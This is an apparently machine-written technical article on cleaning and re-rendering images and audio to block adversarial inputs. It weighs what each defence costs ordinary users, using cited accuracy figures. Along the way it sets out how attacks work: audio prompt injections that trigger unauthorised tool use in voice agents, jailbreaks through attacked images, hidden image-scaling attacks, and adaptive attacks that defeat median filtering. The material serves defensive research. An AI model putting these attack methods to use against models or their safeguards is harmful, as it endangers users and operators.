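# Cleaning and re-rendering images and audio to stop adversarial inputs, and what it costs ordinary users

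## What input cleaning is and what it is meant to stop

Input cleaning means transforming an image or a recording before a machine-learning model receives it, to remove hostile content and keep the legitimate content. Operators compress, blur, filter or resize the file, rebuild it with a second model, or replace it with the text they extract from it. The practice grew out of research on adversarial perturbations, which are small changes computed to make a model err while a person notices little or nothing.

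Dziugaite, Ghahramani and Roy (2016), in *A study of the effect of JPG compression on adversarial images*, gave an image classifier a photograph of an agama, a kind of lizard, and it assigned "agama" a probability of 0.99. They then made an adversarial change to the photograph, shifting the pixel values by 1/255 of the brightness range. The picture looked the same, but the classifier now assigned 0.93 to "rock crab" and 0.00006 to "agama". When they saved the altered picture as an ordinary JPEG, the probability of "agama" rose to 0.96.

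Carlini's web page *Audio Adversarial Examples* has sound samples of the equivalent attack on speech. In one clip a speaker reads "without the dataset the article is useless". A second clip sounds nearly identical, but a speech recogniser transcribes it as an order to a voice assistant to open a web address. According to the page, a close listener can hear the difference. In *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition* (2019), Qin, Carlini and colleagues made the change harder to hear by hiding it beneath louder sounds at nearby frequencies. Listeners reported background noise in 23% of these clips and 19% of untouched ones, which was not a statistically significant difference.

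### The pipeline and its two conditions

Write x for the original input, d for the attacker's change, f for the model and g for the cleaning step. Without cleaning the system computes f(x), and with cleaning it computes f(g(x)). Guo, Rana and colleagues (2017), in *Countering Adversarial Images Using Input Transformations*, set the problem up in this way for images, and it carries over to sound unchanged. A useful g has to meet two conditions:

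- f(g(x + d)) gives the right answer for an attacked input.
- f(g(x)) still gives the right answer for an ordinary one.

The right answer for a classifier is the correct label, and for a speech recogniser it is the words spoken. The right answer for a vision-language or audio-language model (a language model that also takes images or sound as input) is a response that serves the user's actual request.

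A cleaning function g that does nothing leaves ordinary inputs intact but fails the first condition, because it leaves the attack intact too. A g that turns every input into a plain grey square removes every possible perturbation d, but it fails both conditions because it also removes the information needed for the right answer. Practical methods fall between these extremes, and they must work without any information about whether someone has tampered with the file.

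The mildest cleaning methods only normalise inputs, converting them to a standard form such as one loudness, sampling rate, image size or file format. Compressing and restoring the input with a codec such as JPEG or MP3 goes further and discards detail. Purification uses a generative model to rebuild the input as a plausible natural image or recording. Re-rendering is the most drastic method. The system recognises the text or speech in the input and passes on only the resulting text, or a new image or recording made from it.

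### Why throwing information away might work

Natural photographs are a tiny fraction of all possible grids of pixels; a grid filled at random looks like static. Dziugaite and colleagues hypothesize that an adversarial change moves an image outside the set of natural photographs, where training never constrained the classifier. JPEG compression might move the image back, because it can only produce JPEG images.

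Dziugaite and colleagues took the difference that compression makes to an attacked image, shuffled its values across the pixels and added the result to the attacked image. This disturbs the image just as much, but without the structure. Accuracy on the attacked images was 48% after real compression and 7% after the shuffled version, so the amount of disturbance does not explain the benefit. The benefit seems to depend on what compression removes, and *The Effects of JPEG and JPEG2000 Compression on Attacks using Adversarial Examples* (2018) attributes most of it to suppressing high-frequency content, the detail that varies from one pixel to the next. Dziugaite and colleagues say they do not yet understand why compression reverses small perturbations.

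Cleaning can also remove some attacks hidden in sound. *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) excludes attacks that hide beneath masking sounds from its comparison because earlier work had removed them with simple filtering. If people cannot hear part of a signal, they won't miss it when an operator deletes it.

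Ordinary inputs also depend on fine detail. Examples include small print, a hairline crack in an X-ray image, and the "s" and "f" sounds of a quiet speaker, and g cannot distinguish these from an attacker's changes. Guo and colleagues' classifier was right on about 76% of ordinary photographs. When they retrained it to work behind each of three cleaning steps, it was right on 65 to 70% with no attacker present, a loss of six to eleven percentage points for ordinary users.

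### Three kinds of hostile content

How much a cleaning step can remove depends on how the attacker's content travels.

Fine perturbations, like the one in the agama photograph, alter details that people ignore. Cleaning can often destroy these perturbations if the attacker did not prepare for it. They do not have to resemble noise, though. Chen and colleagues shape theirs to sound like the natural echo of a room.

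Some attacks use instructions that a person can read or hear, such as a line of text on a photographed poster or a voice in a meeting recording that tells the assistant to send the minutes to an outside address. Chen and colleagues note that mixing speech into a recording works only on models that follow spoken instructions, and that people can hear it. Compression and filtering cannot remove these instructions without also making the legitimate words unintelligible.

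Most systems shrink a large picture before passing it to the model, and an attacker can arrange the pixels so that words invisible at full size appear in the smaller copy. Cleaning can stop this only if the operator controls the shrinking, and a badly chosen cleaning step can itself reveal the words.

The attacker's aim is separate from the route the attack takes. In a prompt injection, someone places instructions in material that a model processes, and the model follows them as if its user had given them. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce content its safety training would otherwise make it refuse. Chen and colleagues use "prompt injection" for both. They call it direct when the attacker is the user, typically with a jailbreak, and indirect when a third party tampers only with the data. Limiting the term to third-party attacks distinguishes it from jailbreaking and is more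 useful to an operator, because the user is usually the victim of an injection but often the author of a jailbreak.

Attackers can pursue either aim with a fine perturbation. In *When Good Sounds Go Adversarial*, Dingeto, Kwon and colleagues (2025) altered a spoken question about the weather so that five audio-language models gave harmful answers in roughly 60 to 78% of attempts, depending on which automatic judge scored them. Chen and colleagues tested third-party injections on 13 audio-language models and reported average success rates of 79 to 96% on previously unseen user requests. The injections succeeded much less often against SpeechGPT, at 15 to 42%.

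Chen and colleagues also tested whether four simple signal distortions, including resampling and filtering, could detect the altered clips. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation, all four scored below 0.6. The researchers suspect that such distortions leave the echo-like change in place. If they are right, the distortions are also less likely to work for cleaning, though a detection test is only indirect evidence of that.

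### The measures

The perturbation budget, written ε (epsilon), is the largest change a test allows to any pixel or audio sample, for example 8 of 255 brightness levels. The attacker may alter every pixel or sample by up to that amount. *Adversarial Examples* (Serban, Poll and Visser, 2018) describes the two common alternatives, which are to count the changed pixels or to measure the straight-line (Euclidean) distance between the original and altered images. Budgets that use different measures are not comparable.

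Sound needs extra care. Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Audio Adversarial Examples*, the paper behind the voice case above, compare the loudest sample of the change with the loudest sample of the speech, in decibels:

distortion = 20 · log₁₀(max |d| / max |x|)

Their changes averaged −31 dB, about one thirty-fifth of the speech's peak, which they liken to the gap between a quiet room and a person talking. Dingeto and colleagues allowed a change of 0.2 on a scale where the loudest possible sample is 1. That is only 14 dB below the maximum, which is hard to call small. All six of their listeners still recognised the weather question, but nobody asked them whether the clip sounded odd, which a listener can notice even while understanding every word.

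Clean accuracy and robust accuracy measure how often the two conditions hold. Clean accuracy is the share of unattacked inputs for which f(g(x)) is correct, so it includes any errors the cleaning step causes. Robust accuracy is the share of inputs for which f(g(x + d)) is correct when a stated attack chooses d within a stated budget. It is meaningful only when both the attack and the budget are reported.

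The attack success rate is the share of attacks that achieve their aim, which varies widely between papers. Guo and colleagues count every prediction that changes. Carlini and Wagner count only exact transcriptions of the phrase they chose, and still reached 100%. Robust accuracy also reflects mistakes the classifier makes without an attack, so subtracting it from 100% does not give the attack success rate. Dziugaite and colleagues' classifier erred on 77% of attacked images, but it had erred on 42% of the same images before the attack.

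For speech the usual measure is word error rate:

word error rate = (wrong words + missing words + added words) / words actually spoken

If someone says "stop now" and the transcript has five words, none of them right, the word error rate is 250%, because two wrong words and three added ones make five errors for two spoken words. The rate is easy to misread without knowing the reference text. Qin and colleagues score attacked clips against the *attacker's* phrase, so a word error rate of 0% means the attack succeeded completely.

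### What a gradient gives an attacker

During training, a loss function measures the gap between the model's output and the right answer as a single number. The gradient shows which way to change each adjustable quantity to raise the loss, and how steeply the loss rises. Training uses the gradient to adjust the model's weights and lower the loss. An attacker leaves the weights alone and takes the gradient with respect to the input, which shows whether making each pixel brighter or darker would raise the loss. The agama picture measured 221 by 221 pixels with three colour values each, or nearly 147,000 numbers. Small changes to that many numbers add up if they all follow the gradient, but mostly cancel out if they are random.

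An attacker needs the model's weights to compute an exact gradient. Without them, the attacker can compute the change to the input on a similar public model and hope that it also works on the target. Chen and colleagues used this method against three commercial voice agents from Microsoft and Mistral AI, and clips that had already worked on public models triggered unauthorised tool use in 41 to 65% of trials.

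An attacker who ignores the cleaning step g looks for a change d to the input x that breaks the model's output f(x + d), and cleaning then disrupts the attack more or less by luck. In an adaptive attack, the attacker accounts for the cleaning and looks for a d that breaks f(g(x + d)). Guo and colleagues report that their best defence eliminated 60% of attacks by opponents who had the model's weights but did not know about the transformation.

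Qin and colleagues passed audio clips through simulated room echo, which isn't a practical defence but does serve as an example of g. Attacks that ignored the echo had a success rate of 0%. Attacks computed over many simulated rooms succeeded more than 60% of the time in rooms that weren't used to compute them. But listeners heard noise in all of those clips, and in 83% of clips from a version tuned to be quieter, compared with 6% of clean clips. So even a g that an attacker can beat may force them to make changes large enough for people to notice, which helps if someone is listening. The echo also made ordinary speech harder to recognise. The recogniser's word error rate was 4.47% on 1,000 clean clips without the echo and 15.42% on 100 with it, though this comparison is rough because the samples differ.

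### History

The idea of compressing images to undo an attack dates from 2016. Two years earlier, Gu and Rigazio had tried to remove perturbations with an autoencoder, a network that squeezes an input down and rebuilds it. According to Dziugaite and colleagues, it removed the noise well, but the autoencoder and classifier together were even easier to attack than the classifier alone. Dziugaite and colleagues noted that nearly all image data sets consist of JPEG files, and tried compressing the attacked images again. When the attack could change each pixel value by at most 1 on a 255-point scale, compression raised accuracy from 23 to 48%. With a limit of 5, accuracy rose from 11 to 26%, and with a limit of 10, from 9 to 17%, although even the largest pixel changes were barely visible to an untrained eye. They judged JPEG "far from a solution". Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio independently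 tested compression in 2016, and Guo and colleagues tested five transformations in 2017.

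## Cleaning images: compression, colour reduction, smoothing and regeneration

The mildest method for cleaning images rounds the brightness of each pixel to a coarser scale. The strongest covers the picture in random noise and has a generative model rebuild it. The stronger methods replace part of the user's image with guesses about what was there.

### Reducing the number of brightness levels

An ordinary image file stores each pixel's red, green and blue values in 8 bits each, which allows 256 levels per colour. Bit-depth reduction rounds every value to the nearest of a smaller number of levels, and the operator chooses how many bits to keep. Guo and colleagues kept 3 bits, which leaves eight levels: 0, 36, 73, 109, 146, 182, 219 and 255.

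Suppose colour reduction rounds each pixel value to the nearest of eight evenly spaced levels from 0 to 255, which are about 36.4 apart. If an attacker raises a value from 112 to 120, both numbers round to 109 and the change disappears. If the attacker raises a value from 124 to 132, the original rounds to 109 and the altered one to 146, so a shift of 8 becomes a shift of about 36. When pixel values are spread evenly over the scale, a shift of 8 pushes about 22% of them (8 divided by 36.4) across a rounding boundary. The average shift is still 8 (0.22 × 36.4), but it is concentrated in fewer pixels. Measured as straight-line distance, the perturbation roughly doubles, because that measure gives large jumps extra weight.

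If a model only added up weighted pixel values, bit-depth reduction would not weaken the attack on average. It can help only where pixel values are unevenly spread, or where the network reacts less to a few large jumps than to many small ones. It suits scanned pages because black ink and white paper lie at the two ends of the scale, where rounding removes any shift of up to 18 levels. It can work poorly on a clear sky, where thousands of neighbouring pixels have almost the same value and may all lie next to the same rounding boundary.

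Ordinary users lose faint contrast, and smooth gradients turn into bands. For example, light grey print (level 205) disappears on off-white paper (level 230) because both round to 219.

### JPEG compression

JPEG also rounds, but it rounds patterns instead of pixels. Zhang and Gao (2021), in *Countering Adversarial Examples*, describe the steps:

1. The software converts red, green and blue into one brightness channel and two colour channels.
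2. It cuts each channel into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels.
3. It applies the discrete cosine transform, which rewrites the 64 values of a block as 64 coefficients. Each coefficient gives the strength of one wave pattern, from an even tone to the finest checkerboard.
4. It divides each coefficient by a number from a quantisation table and rounds the result to a whole number. Decompression multiplies by the same number again.

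The table has larger divisors for fine patterns, because people are less likely to notice when those patterns are lost. Lowering the quality setting scales up all the divisors, which makes the rounding coarser. Guo and colleagues tested quality 75 out of 100, as did Zhang and Gao.

With a divisor of 16, the software stores a coefficient of 35 as 2 and restores it as 32. If an attacker has raised the coefficient to 39, the software still restores it as 32, so the change disappears. But if the attacker raises a coefficient from 38 to 42, the restored value rises from 32 to 48, and a change of 4 becomes a change of 16. JPEG does better than bit-depth reduction because its coefficients cluster around zero. In photographs, the coefficients for fine patterns cluster most tightly, so rounding usually removes small changes to them. Changes to broad patterns, where the divisors are small, are more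 likely to survive.

The divisor needed depends on the size of the perturbation. Changing each pixel by at most ε levels can move a coefficient by at most 8ε, so a coefficient that started exactly on a multiple of the divisor rounds back to it if the divisor is larger than 16ε. Zhang and Gao designed for an ε of about 1 and used a divisor of 16 for patterns in which the photograph dominates. For patterns in which the perturbation has a larger share, they used 50, which they found by search. For an ε of 8, the 16ε rule gives a divisor of 128, which would erase most of the detail in a photograph.

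Their measurements fit this arithmetic. Compression at quality 75 lowered a classifier's accuracy on ordinary photographs from 65.4% to 60.5%. Two attacks that make very small changes had cut its accuracy to below 10%, and compression brought it back to about 60%, close to its score on compressed ordinary photographs. Against a cruder attack that shifts every pixel by the maximum allowed amount, accuracy after compression was 41% for a shift of 2 levels, 29% for 4 and 21% for 8. The attacker in these tests did not know about the compression.

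Compression can also reduce accuracy on attacked images. Zhang and Gao computed attack images on a different network and tested them on this one. For one attack at 2 levels, accuracy was 56.1% without compression and 52.9% with it. The attack had transferred so poorly that compression caused more errors than it corrected.

An operator who controls the classifier can reduce the loss of accuracy by training it further on compressed images. Zhang and Gao did this at qualities from 90 down to 30, with random noise added, and found that each version worked best at the quality it had trained on. Versions adapted to heavy compression did poorly on untouched images. They then combined five versions, used their own divisors and skipped the conversion to brightness and colour channels. This combination reached 66.5% accuracy on ordinary images, slightly above the undefended classifier. It requires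 five model runs per image, and an operator who only rents access to a model cannot use it.

### Cropping and rescaling

Guo and colleagues cut 30 random squares from each image of 224 by 224 pixels. Each square measured 90 by 90 pixels, about 16% of the picture. They enlarged the squares to the full image size, ran the classifier on all 30 and averaged the predictions. The operator chooses the size and number of the squares.

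The perturbation stays in the image, now magnified two and a half times and slightly blurred. Its position and scale no longer match those the attacker computed it for, which is often enough to make it fail. An attacker who prepares for shifts and enlargements can make a perturbation that still works after them.

The method suits classifiers because they output lists of probabilities, which can be averaged. A vision-language model returns sentences, and there is no obvious way to average 30 written answers. Cropping may also cut a line of text in half or leave out the object the user is asking about, and rescaling can reveal words hidden in the image.

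### Total variation minimisation

Total variation is a measure of how much an image changes from each pixel to the next. This method first discards a random selection of the pixel values. It then looks for the smoothest image z that still agrees with the rest of the received image x:

minimise over z: ‖M ⊙ (z − x)‖₂ + λ · TV(z)

M is 1 where the method has kept a value and 0 where it has discarded one, and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry, so the first term measures disagreement at the kept values only. To get TV(z), the software subtracts each row of pixels from the next and each column from the next, takes the straight-line length of every difference, and adds up the lengths over the three colours. The weight λ sets the amount of smoothing. Guo and colleagues used 0.03 and discarded each value with a probability of one half. (Their printed formula has 1 − M where their text implies M. With half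 the values discarded at random, the two are equivalent.)

The method removes a faint ripple on a plain wall because the ripple adds to the total variation and removing it causes little disagreement with the kept values. It keeps the outline of a dark chair against that wall because flattening the outline would cause a large disagreement. It also smooths grass, fabric and thin pale lines, which are more like the ripple than the outline. In Guo and colleagues' example, the perturbation has nearly disappeared from the background, but the textured parts of the picture have changed visibly. They expected these changes to matter little because no attacker designed them.

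### Image quilting

Quilting rebuilds the whole picture from pieces of other photographs. The operator first collects a database of small patches from untampered images. Guo and colleagues took a million patches of 5 by 5 pixels from the training photographs. For each position in the received image, the software finds the K most similar patches, picks one at random and pastes it in. It then chooses the seams between overlapping patches that show least. The operator chooses the patch size, the database and K, which Guo and colleagues set to 1 in some experiments and 10 in others.

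No pixel from the attacker reaches the model, but the attacker still has some influence because the replacement patches are chosen for their similarity to the received image. With patches this small, the result keeps the rough layout of the scene, but its texture comes from the database. Small print would be badly distorted, since a database of random photograph patches contains few pieces of letters.

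### The 2017 experiments

Guo and colleagues tested all five methods on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, using a standard classifier, ResNet-50. The first of their four attacks moves every pixel value up or down by the same amount, whichever raises the classifier's loss, and the second repeats this in ten steps. The other two, DeepFool and the Carlini-Wagner attack, search for a change with a small straight-line length. In the main comparisons, the length of the change was about 6% of the length of the image, with both measured as vectors of pixel values.

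The first experiment tested cleaning the attacked images without changing the classifier. With averaging over crops, the classifier labelled 40 to 60% of them correctly, against a ceiling of 76% on untouched photographs. With total variation minimisation or quilting, it labelled 30 to 40% correctly. Quilting's accuracy barely fell as the attacks grew stronger, but quilting made the classifier much less accurate on ordinary images. The comparison favoured cropping, because the classifier had been trained on random crops but not on smoothed or quilted images.

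So Guo and colleagues retrained the classifier behind each cleaning step. With quilting, it was now right on 70% of ordinary images and 64 to 66% of attacked ones, but these were the same attacked images as before, computed against the old classifier. When they computed new ones against the retrained classifier, still without taking the quilting into account, accuracy was 31 to 40%, much the same as without retraining. Total variation minimisation gave 31 to 48% in this test and cropping 41 to 50%. Bit-depth reduction and JPEG were weaker still. Retraining reduced the accuracy that ordinary users lost to cleaning, but most of its benefit under attack depended on the attacker not having the new classifier.

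Guo and colleagues credited the success of their better methods to randomness and to the lack of a usable gradient through the cleaning step. But Zhang and Gao report that an attack using an approximate gradient instead cut accuracy to 0% for total variation minimisation and 1% for JPEG.

### Purification by diffusion

Developers train a diffusion model to remove random noise from images, a little at a time, until it can turn pure noise into a plausible picture. Purification uses only the last part of that process. The software adds a moderate amount of noise to the received image, and the model then removes it:

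x(t) = √α(t) · x + √(1 − α(t)) · n

Here n is random noise and t runs from 0 to 1. As t rises, α falls from 1 to almost 0, so the result contains less of the picture and more noise. The operator's main setting is the t at which to stop adding noise. *Diffusion-based Cumulative Adversarial Purification for Vision Language Models* (Fu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives a schedule from which the amount of noise at each t can be calculated. If pixel values run from −1 to 1, as is usual for these models, the noise has a standard deviation of about 10 brightness levels at t = 0.02, about 18 at t = 0.04 and about 32 at t = 0.075. DiffPure, the method that introduced diffusion purification in 2022, uses a fixed setting of t = 0.075.

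Adding more noise (a larger t) protects against larger perturbations. As the noise grows, an attacked image and its original become harder to tell apart, so a model that rebuilds either one should produce the same kind of picture. But more noise also destroys more of the original, and the model fills the gaps with whatever is plausible. Nguyen, Ta and colleagues (2026), in *NADD*, call it a "purification error" when the rebuilt image belongs to a different class from the original. In their example photograph of a panda holding a stick of bamboo, fine details such as the stick start to degrade at one noise level, and the panda is no longer recognisable at four times that level. The result can still look like a clean photograph, so someone who checks only the output may not notice that anything is missing.

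### Purification in front of vision-language models

Fu and colleagues built DiffCAP for vision-language models. A fixed t is too large for some images and too small for others, so DiffCAP adds noise in steps of 0.01. After each step, it computes an embedding of the image, a list of numbers that represents its content, with CLIP, a common image encoder. DiffCAP stops adding noise when the embeddings before and after a step have a cosine similarity of at least 0.96 (1 means they point in the same direction). It then passes the image to the diffusion model.

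They found the threshold by adding noise to 100 pairs of clean and attacked images until the similarity scores of the two groups were statistically indistinguishable. They reason that an attacked image sits at an unstable point, where a little noise changes its embedding a lot, and that the embedding settles once the noise overwhelms the attack. They also prove that enough noise restores the original label. The proof assumes that the classifier still favours the right label for the original image at every noise level, including the last, where almost nothing of the picture is left. This makes the proof more useful as an explanation of the design than as a guarantee that it works.

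The main tests used two models, OpenFlamingo with 9 billion parameters and LLaVA-1.5 with 7 billion, on 500 images per data set. The attacker had access to the model's gradients but did not know about the cleaning. The table gives LLaVA's scores on ordinary images and on images with a perturbation of up to 4 levels. CIDEr measures how closely a caption matches captions written by people, and can exceed 100. JPEG-DL is a version of JPEG with trainable settings.

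| Cleaning step | Captions, COCO (CIDEr): ordinary / attacked | General questions, VQAv2 (% right): ordinary / attacked | Questions about text in the image, TextVQA (% right): ordinary / attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 115.5 / 3.1 | 74.5 / 0.0 | 37.1 / 0.0 |
| JPEG-DL | 113.3 / 77.2 | 68.8 / 45.8 | 34.6 / 21.1 |
| DiffPure | 106.5 / 105.0 | 67.3 / 66.0 | 20.9 / 22.2 |
| DiffCAP | 120.4 / 116.9 | 70.3 / 68.5 | 28.3 / 28.9 |

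For captions and general questions, DiffCAP recovers nearly all of the lost performance with modest drawbacks. The higher caption score on ordinary images is probably due to chance, since the score fell from 125.9 to 122.2 on a separate sample of 100 images.

Cleaning harms ordinary users mainly when a model has to read text in an image. On unattacked images, LLaVA lost almost a quarter of its correct answers about text with DiffCAP and more than two fifths with DiffPure. OpenFlamingo lost about a fifth with DiffCAP, falling from 23.8% to 18.6%. Letters consist of fine detail, which noise covers first, and a denoiser that repaints a blurred word cannot determine what the word was. The stopping rule may not help much, since altering a few letters can leave the embedding of the whole scene unchanged.

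JPEG-DL, the milder method, can be the better choice for a service that mostly receives receipts, forms or screenshots. With perturbations of up to 2 levels, it scored 27.2% on attacked TextVQA images, compared with 29.0% for DiffCAP, and it was more than six points ahead on ordinary ones. But it gave much less protection against larger perturbations. At 16 levels, LLaVA's caption score on attacked images was 5.0 with JPEG-DL, 100.0 with DiffPure and 109.7 with DiffCAP.

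Part of DiffCAP's lead over DiffPure comes from using less noise. When Fu and colleagues ran DiffPure at t = 0.02 instead of 0.075, the gap in caption scores under a 2-level attack shrank from 11.2 to 5.2 points. But under an 8-level attack that took account of the cleaning, DiffPure trailed by 18.2 points at the lower setting and 11.7 at the higher one. DiffCAP is also not fully automatic. Fu and colleagues set a minimum t of 0.04 for attacks above 4 levels, but an operator does not know in advance how strong an attack will be. Applying that minimum to everyone would add more noise to many ordinary images.

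They also tested targeted attacks, including one meant to make a third model, MiniGPT-4, describe a picture in words of the attacker's choosing. Similarity between its answers and the attacker's text rose from 0.42 to 0.73 under attack and fell to 0.47 after purification. In a small jailbreak test, the same model gave harmful answers to 16 of 40 forbidden requests with an ordinary image, 24 with an attacked image and 14 with the attacked image purified. Purification removed the attack's effect, but the model still answered some forbidden requests, as it had with an ordinary image.

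DiffCAP took about 1.1 seconds per image and used 2.5 gigabytes of graphics memory, compared with 2.3 seconds and 2.7 gigabytes for DiffPure. JPEG-DL took 0.01 seconds and didn't need a graphics processor.

### Newer purifiers

In 2026, Nguyen and colleagues proposed NADD, a diffusion purification method based on their view that earlier methods add too little noise. NADD adds much more, and during denoising it repeatedly pulls the image back towards the received one so that the content does not drift. Because the received image may contain the attack, NADD aims at a random point a minimum distance away from it and stops pulling before the final steps. It took 1.08 seconds per ImageNet image, against 4.13 for DiffPure on the same processor. Fu and colleagues reported a much shorter time for DiffPure, so timings from different papers are hard to compare.

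*AMRM-Pure* (Dou, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses a model that has learned to fill in hidden patches of an image from the visible ones. The researchers observed that small perturbations make the model do this much worse, so their method adjusts the received pixels step by step, within a small limit, to lower the model's reconstruction error. The simpler version adds no noise to the picture. The limit restricts how much the method can invent, but a low error does not prove that the result is what the user sent. On CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs, the best version kept 93% accuracy on ordinary images. With ImageNet pictures in batches of 32, the simpler version took 31.5 seconds and DiffPure took 81.5.

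Both papers tested image classifiers, and success there may not carry over to models that write text. Fu and colleagues also tested a purifier called CLIPure, which corrects the image's embedding instead of the image itself. Under attacks of 4 levels, it had the highest accuracy of any method on one classification task, at 84.6%. But when it was used to protect LLaVA's captions, it scored 3.4, about the same as no defence. Fu and colleagues suspect this is because CLIPure corrects only the single summary vector that a classifier uses, while a caption depends on the vectors for separate parts of the image.

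### The methods side by side

Costs in the table are for one image, and the settings are those of the experiments above.

| Method | Main setting | What it removes | What it blurs or invents | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bit-depth reduction | Bits kept per colour value (3) | Shifts that do not cross a rounding boundary; it enlarges the others | Loses faint contrast; adds bands to smooth areas | Negligible |
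| JPEG | Quality (75 of 100) | Small changes in fine patterns | Blurs fine texture; adds block edges at low quality | About 0.01 seconds without a graphics processor (JPEG-DL) |
| Cropping and rescaling | Size and number of crops (30 of 90 × 90 pixels) | The alignment of the perturbation, not the perturbation | Loses whatever lies outside a crop | One model run per crop |
| Total variation minimisation | Smoothing weight λ (0.03); share of values discarded (half) | Faint ripples, above all on plain surfaces | Smooths texture and thin lines; fills in the discarded values | An optimisation for every image |
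| Image quilting | Patch size (5 × 5); database; K (1 or 10) | Every original pixel | Takes all texture from other photographs | A search through a million patches for each position |
| Diffusion purification | Noise time t (0.075 fixed), or a stopping threshold (0.96) | Perturbations well below the level of the added noise | Repaints small text and other detail, sometimes wrongly | About 1 to 4 seconds on a graphics processor |
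| Masked reconstruction | Limit on the change; number of steps | Changes that disturb the relations between patches | Shifts pixels towards what the model finds easy to predict | About 1 second or more on a graphics processor, in batches |

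## Resizing images without creating a new attack

Shrinking a picture to the size a model accepts, a form of normalisation, can itself produce the hostile content. In *Seeing is Not Believing*, Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2019) made a 672 by 224 pixel picture that looks like a sheep to people. When an image library shrank it to 224 by 224, the result showed a wolf, and a classifier labelled it "White Wolf". The classifier was right about the picture it received, so making it more robust to adversarial perturbations would not have helped.

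Xiao and colleagues then hid a sheep in each of 935 photographs of other things and sent them to four commercial image-recognition services. Baidu, Aliyun and Tencent gave "sheep" or "goat" as the top label for every photograph. Microsoft Azure tagged more than 60% of them as sheep with a confidence above 0.9. The researchers did not know how the services resized images, but they needed only 150 test pictures to search the likely settings, so keeping the resizing method secret gives little protection. Baidu, Aliyun and Tencent confirmed the problem and began to fix it, and Microsoft acknowledged it and discussed solutions with the researchers. A year later TU Braunschweig (2020), a German university that had studied the problem, said nobody had reported a real attack.

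### Aliasing

Shrinking an image means taking fewer samples of it. According to sampling theory, samples can represent a repeating pattern faithfully only if there are at least two per repetition. The original image can therefore contain patterns that repeat every two pixels. If a system keeps one pixel in every four along a row, the smaller row can represent only patterns that repeat every eight original pixels or more.

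Patterns too fine for the smaller image can reappear in it as different patterns, which is called aliasing. Suppose resizing keeps only every fourth pixel. Stripes that repeat every five pixels then turn into stripes that repeat every 20 pixels of the original, because each sample falls one pixel earlier in the stripe pattern than the last. If every fourth pixel of a light grey row is black and the samples fall on those pixels, the small row is solid black.

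*Adversarial Preprocessing* (Quiring, Klein and colleagues, 2020) identified aliasing as the cause of the sheep-and-wolf effect. The attacker puts the hidden picture only on the pixels that the system will sample, so a person looking at the full-size image sees mostly the unchanged pixels. The usual remedy for accidental aliasing is anti-aliasing, which smooths the image before sampling so that each new pixel is a weighted average of a neighbourhood. This protects against an attacker only if the neighbourhood is large enough.

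### Counting the pixels that matter

Quiring and colleagues give an upper limit for r, the share of the original pixels that affect the result:

r ≤ (σₕ · σᵥ) / (βₕ · βᵥ)

Here β is the reduction factor, σ is the width in pixels of the window the algorithm uses to compute each new pixel, and h and v stand for horizontal and vertical. If the right-hand side is above 1, the windows overlap.

In a fourfold reduction in each direction, one new pixel replaces a block of 16. Nearest-neighbour scaling copies one of the 16. Bilinear scaling without anti-aliasing averages 4 of them, and area averaging uses all 16 with equal weight. Suppose the block is light grey, with a brightness of 200, and the attacker wants the new pixel to be black:

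- Against nearest-neighbour scaling, the attacker blackens one pixel. The average brightness of the block falls only to 187.5, which looks like slight grain.
- Against bilinear scaling, the attacker blackens four pixels, and the average falls to 150.
- Against area averaging, the attacker has to blacken all 16, which leaves a black square that anyone can see at full size.

The attacker can also send a larger file. Many resizing algorithms use a window of fixed width, so they ignore more pixels when they shrink an image further. The table applies the formula to OpenCV 4.1, TensorFlow 1.14 and Pillow 6.0, the versions that Quiring and colleagues examined.

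| Algorithm | Window width | Pixels used per block of 16 (fourfold reduction) | Pixels used per block of 64 (eightfold reduction) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour, all three libraries | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Bilinear, OpenCV and TensorFlow | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Bicubic, OpenCV and TensorFlow | 4 | 16, unequally weighted | 16, unequally weighted |
| Bilinear and bicubic, Pillow | 2 or 4 times the reduction factor | All, with overlap | All, with overlap |
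| Area averaging, all three libraries | The reduction factor | All, equally weighted | All, equally weighted |

An operator cannot judge the risk by the name of the scaling algorithm. All three machine-learning frameworks that Quiring and colleagues examined defaulted to "bilinear" scaling, but only PyTorch, which relied on Pillow, used a version that uses every pixel.

### Tests of robust scaling

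Quiring and colleagues ran the attack on 600 photographs, with reductions between twofold and tenfold. It nearly always gave the classifier the picture the attacker had chosen, even with Pillow, where the lowest success rate was 87%. Thirty-six people looked at samples of the full-size images. They usually missed the hidden picture in images made for OpenCV and TensorFlow at reductions of more than fivefold, but always saw it in images made for Pillow's bilinear and bicubic scaling.

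Robust scaling thus makes the manipulation visible at full size but does not prevent it. This helps when a user looks at the image before submitting it, but much less when a pipeline processes files without human review.

The researchers also designed two attacks against area averaging. Both produced the hidden picture every time the image was shrunk, but they overwrote so much of the cover image that the hidden picture was always visible in it. The second attack typically changed about half of the pixels. Choosing the cover image that most resembled the hidden picture did not conceal it well enough.

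Traces of a failed attack can still confuse a classifier after robust scaling. To remove them, Quiring and colleagues built a filter that finds the pixels the scaling algorithm will use and replaces each with the median of its surroundings. A version that needs less computation uses a random surrounding pixel instead. The median filter restored the original prediction for at least 99.6% of attacked images. On untouched photographs, it preserved about 99% of correct predictions, while the random filter preserved 89 to 98%. Each filter ran almost ten times as fast as the classifier.

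Gao, Shumailov and Fawaz (2021), in *Rethinking Image-Scaling Attacks*, found a weakness in the median filter. Replacing a sheep with a wolf requires changing each median a lot, which means altering many pixels. A fine adversarial perturbation changes each median only slightly, so altering fewer pixels is enough. In their tests, the attacker had 20,000 queries per image and a fixed limit on the change to the image, measured as straight-line distance and adjusted for image size. Attacking the classifier alone succeeded on 53% of images. Also exploiting a threefold reduction in image size raised the success rate to 90% with no protection and 67% with the median filter.

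Gao and colleagues got past four of five defences in this way, including three detectors. They could not get past the random filter, which on average gives every pixel in the window equal influence. Area averaging does the same by design, so it should resist the attack too. Neither protects the classifier from ordinary perturbations, which do not depend on resizing.

### Attacks on AI assistants

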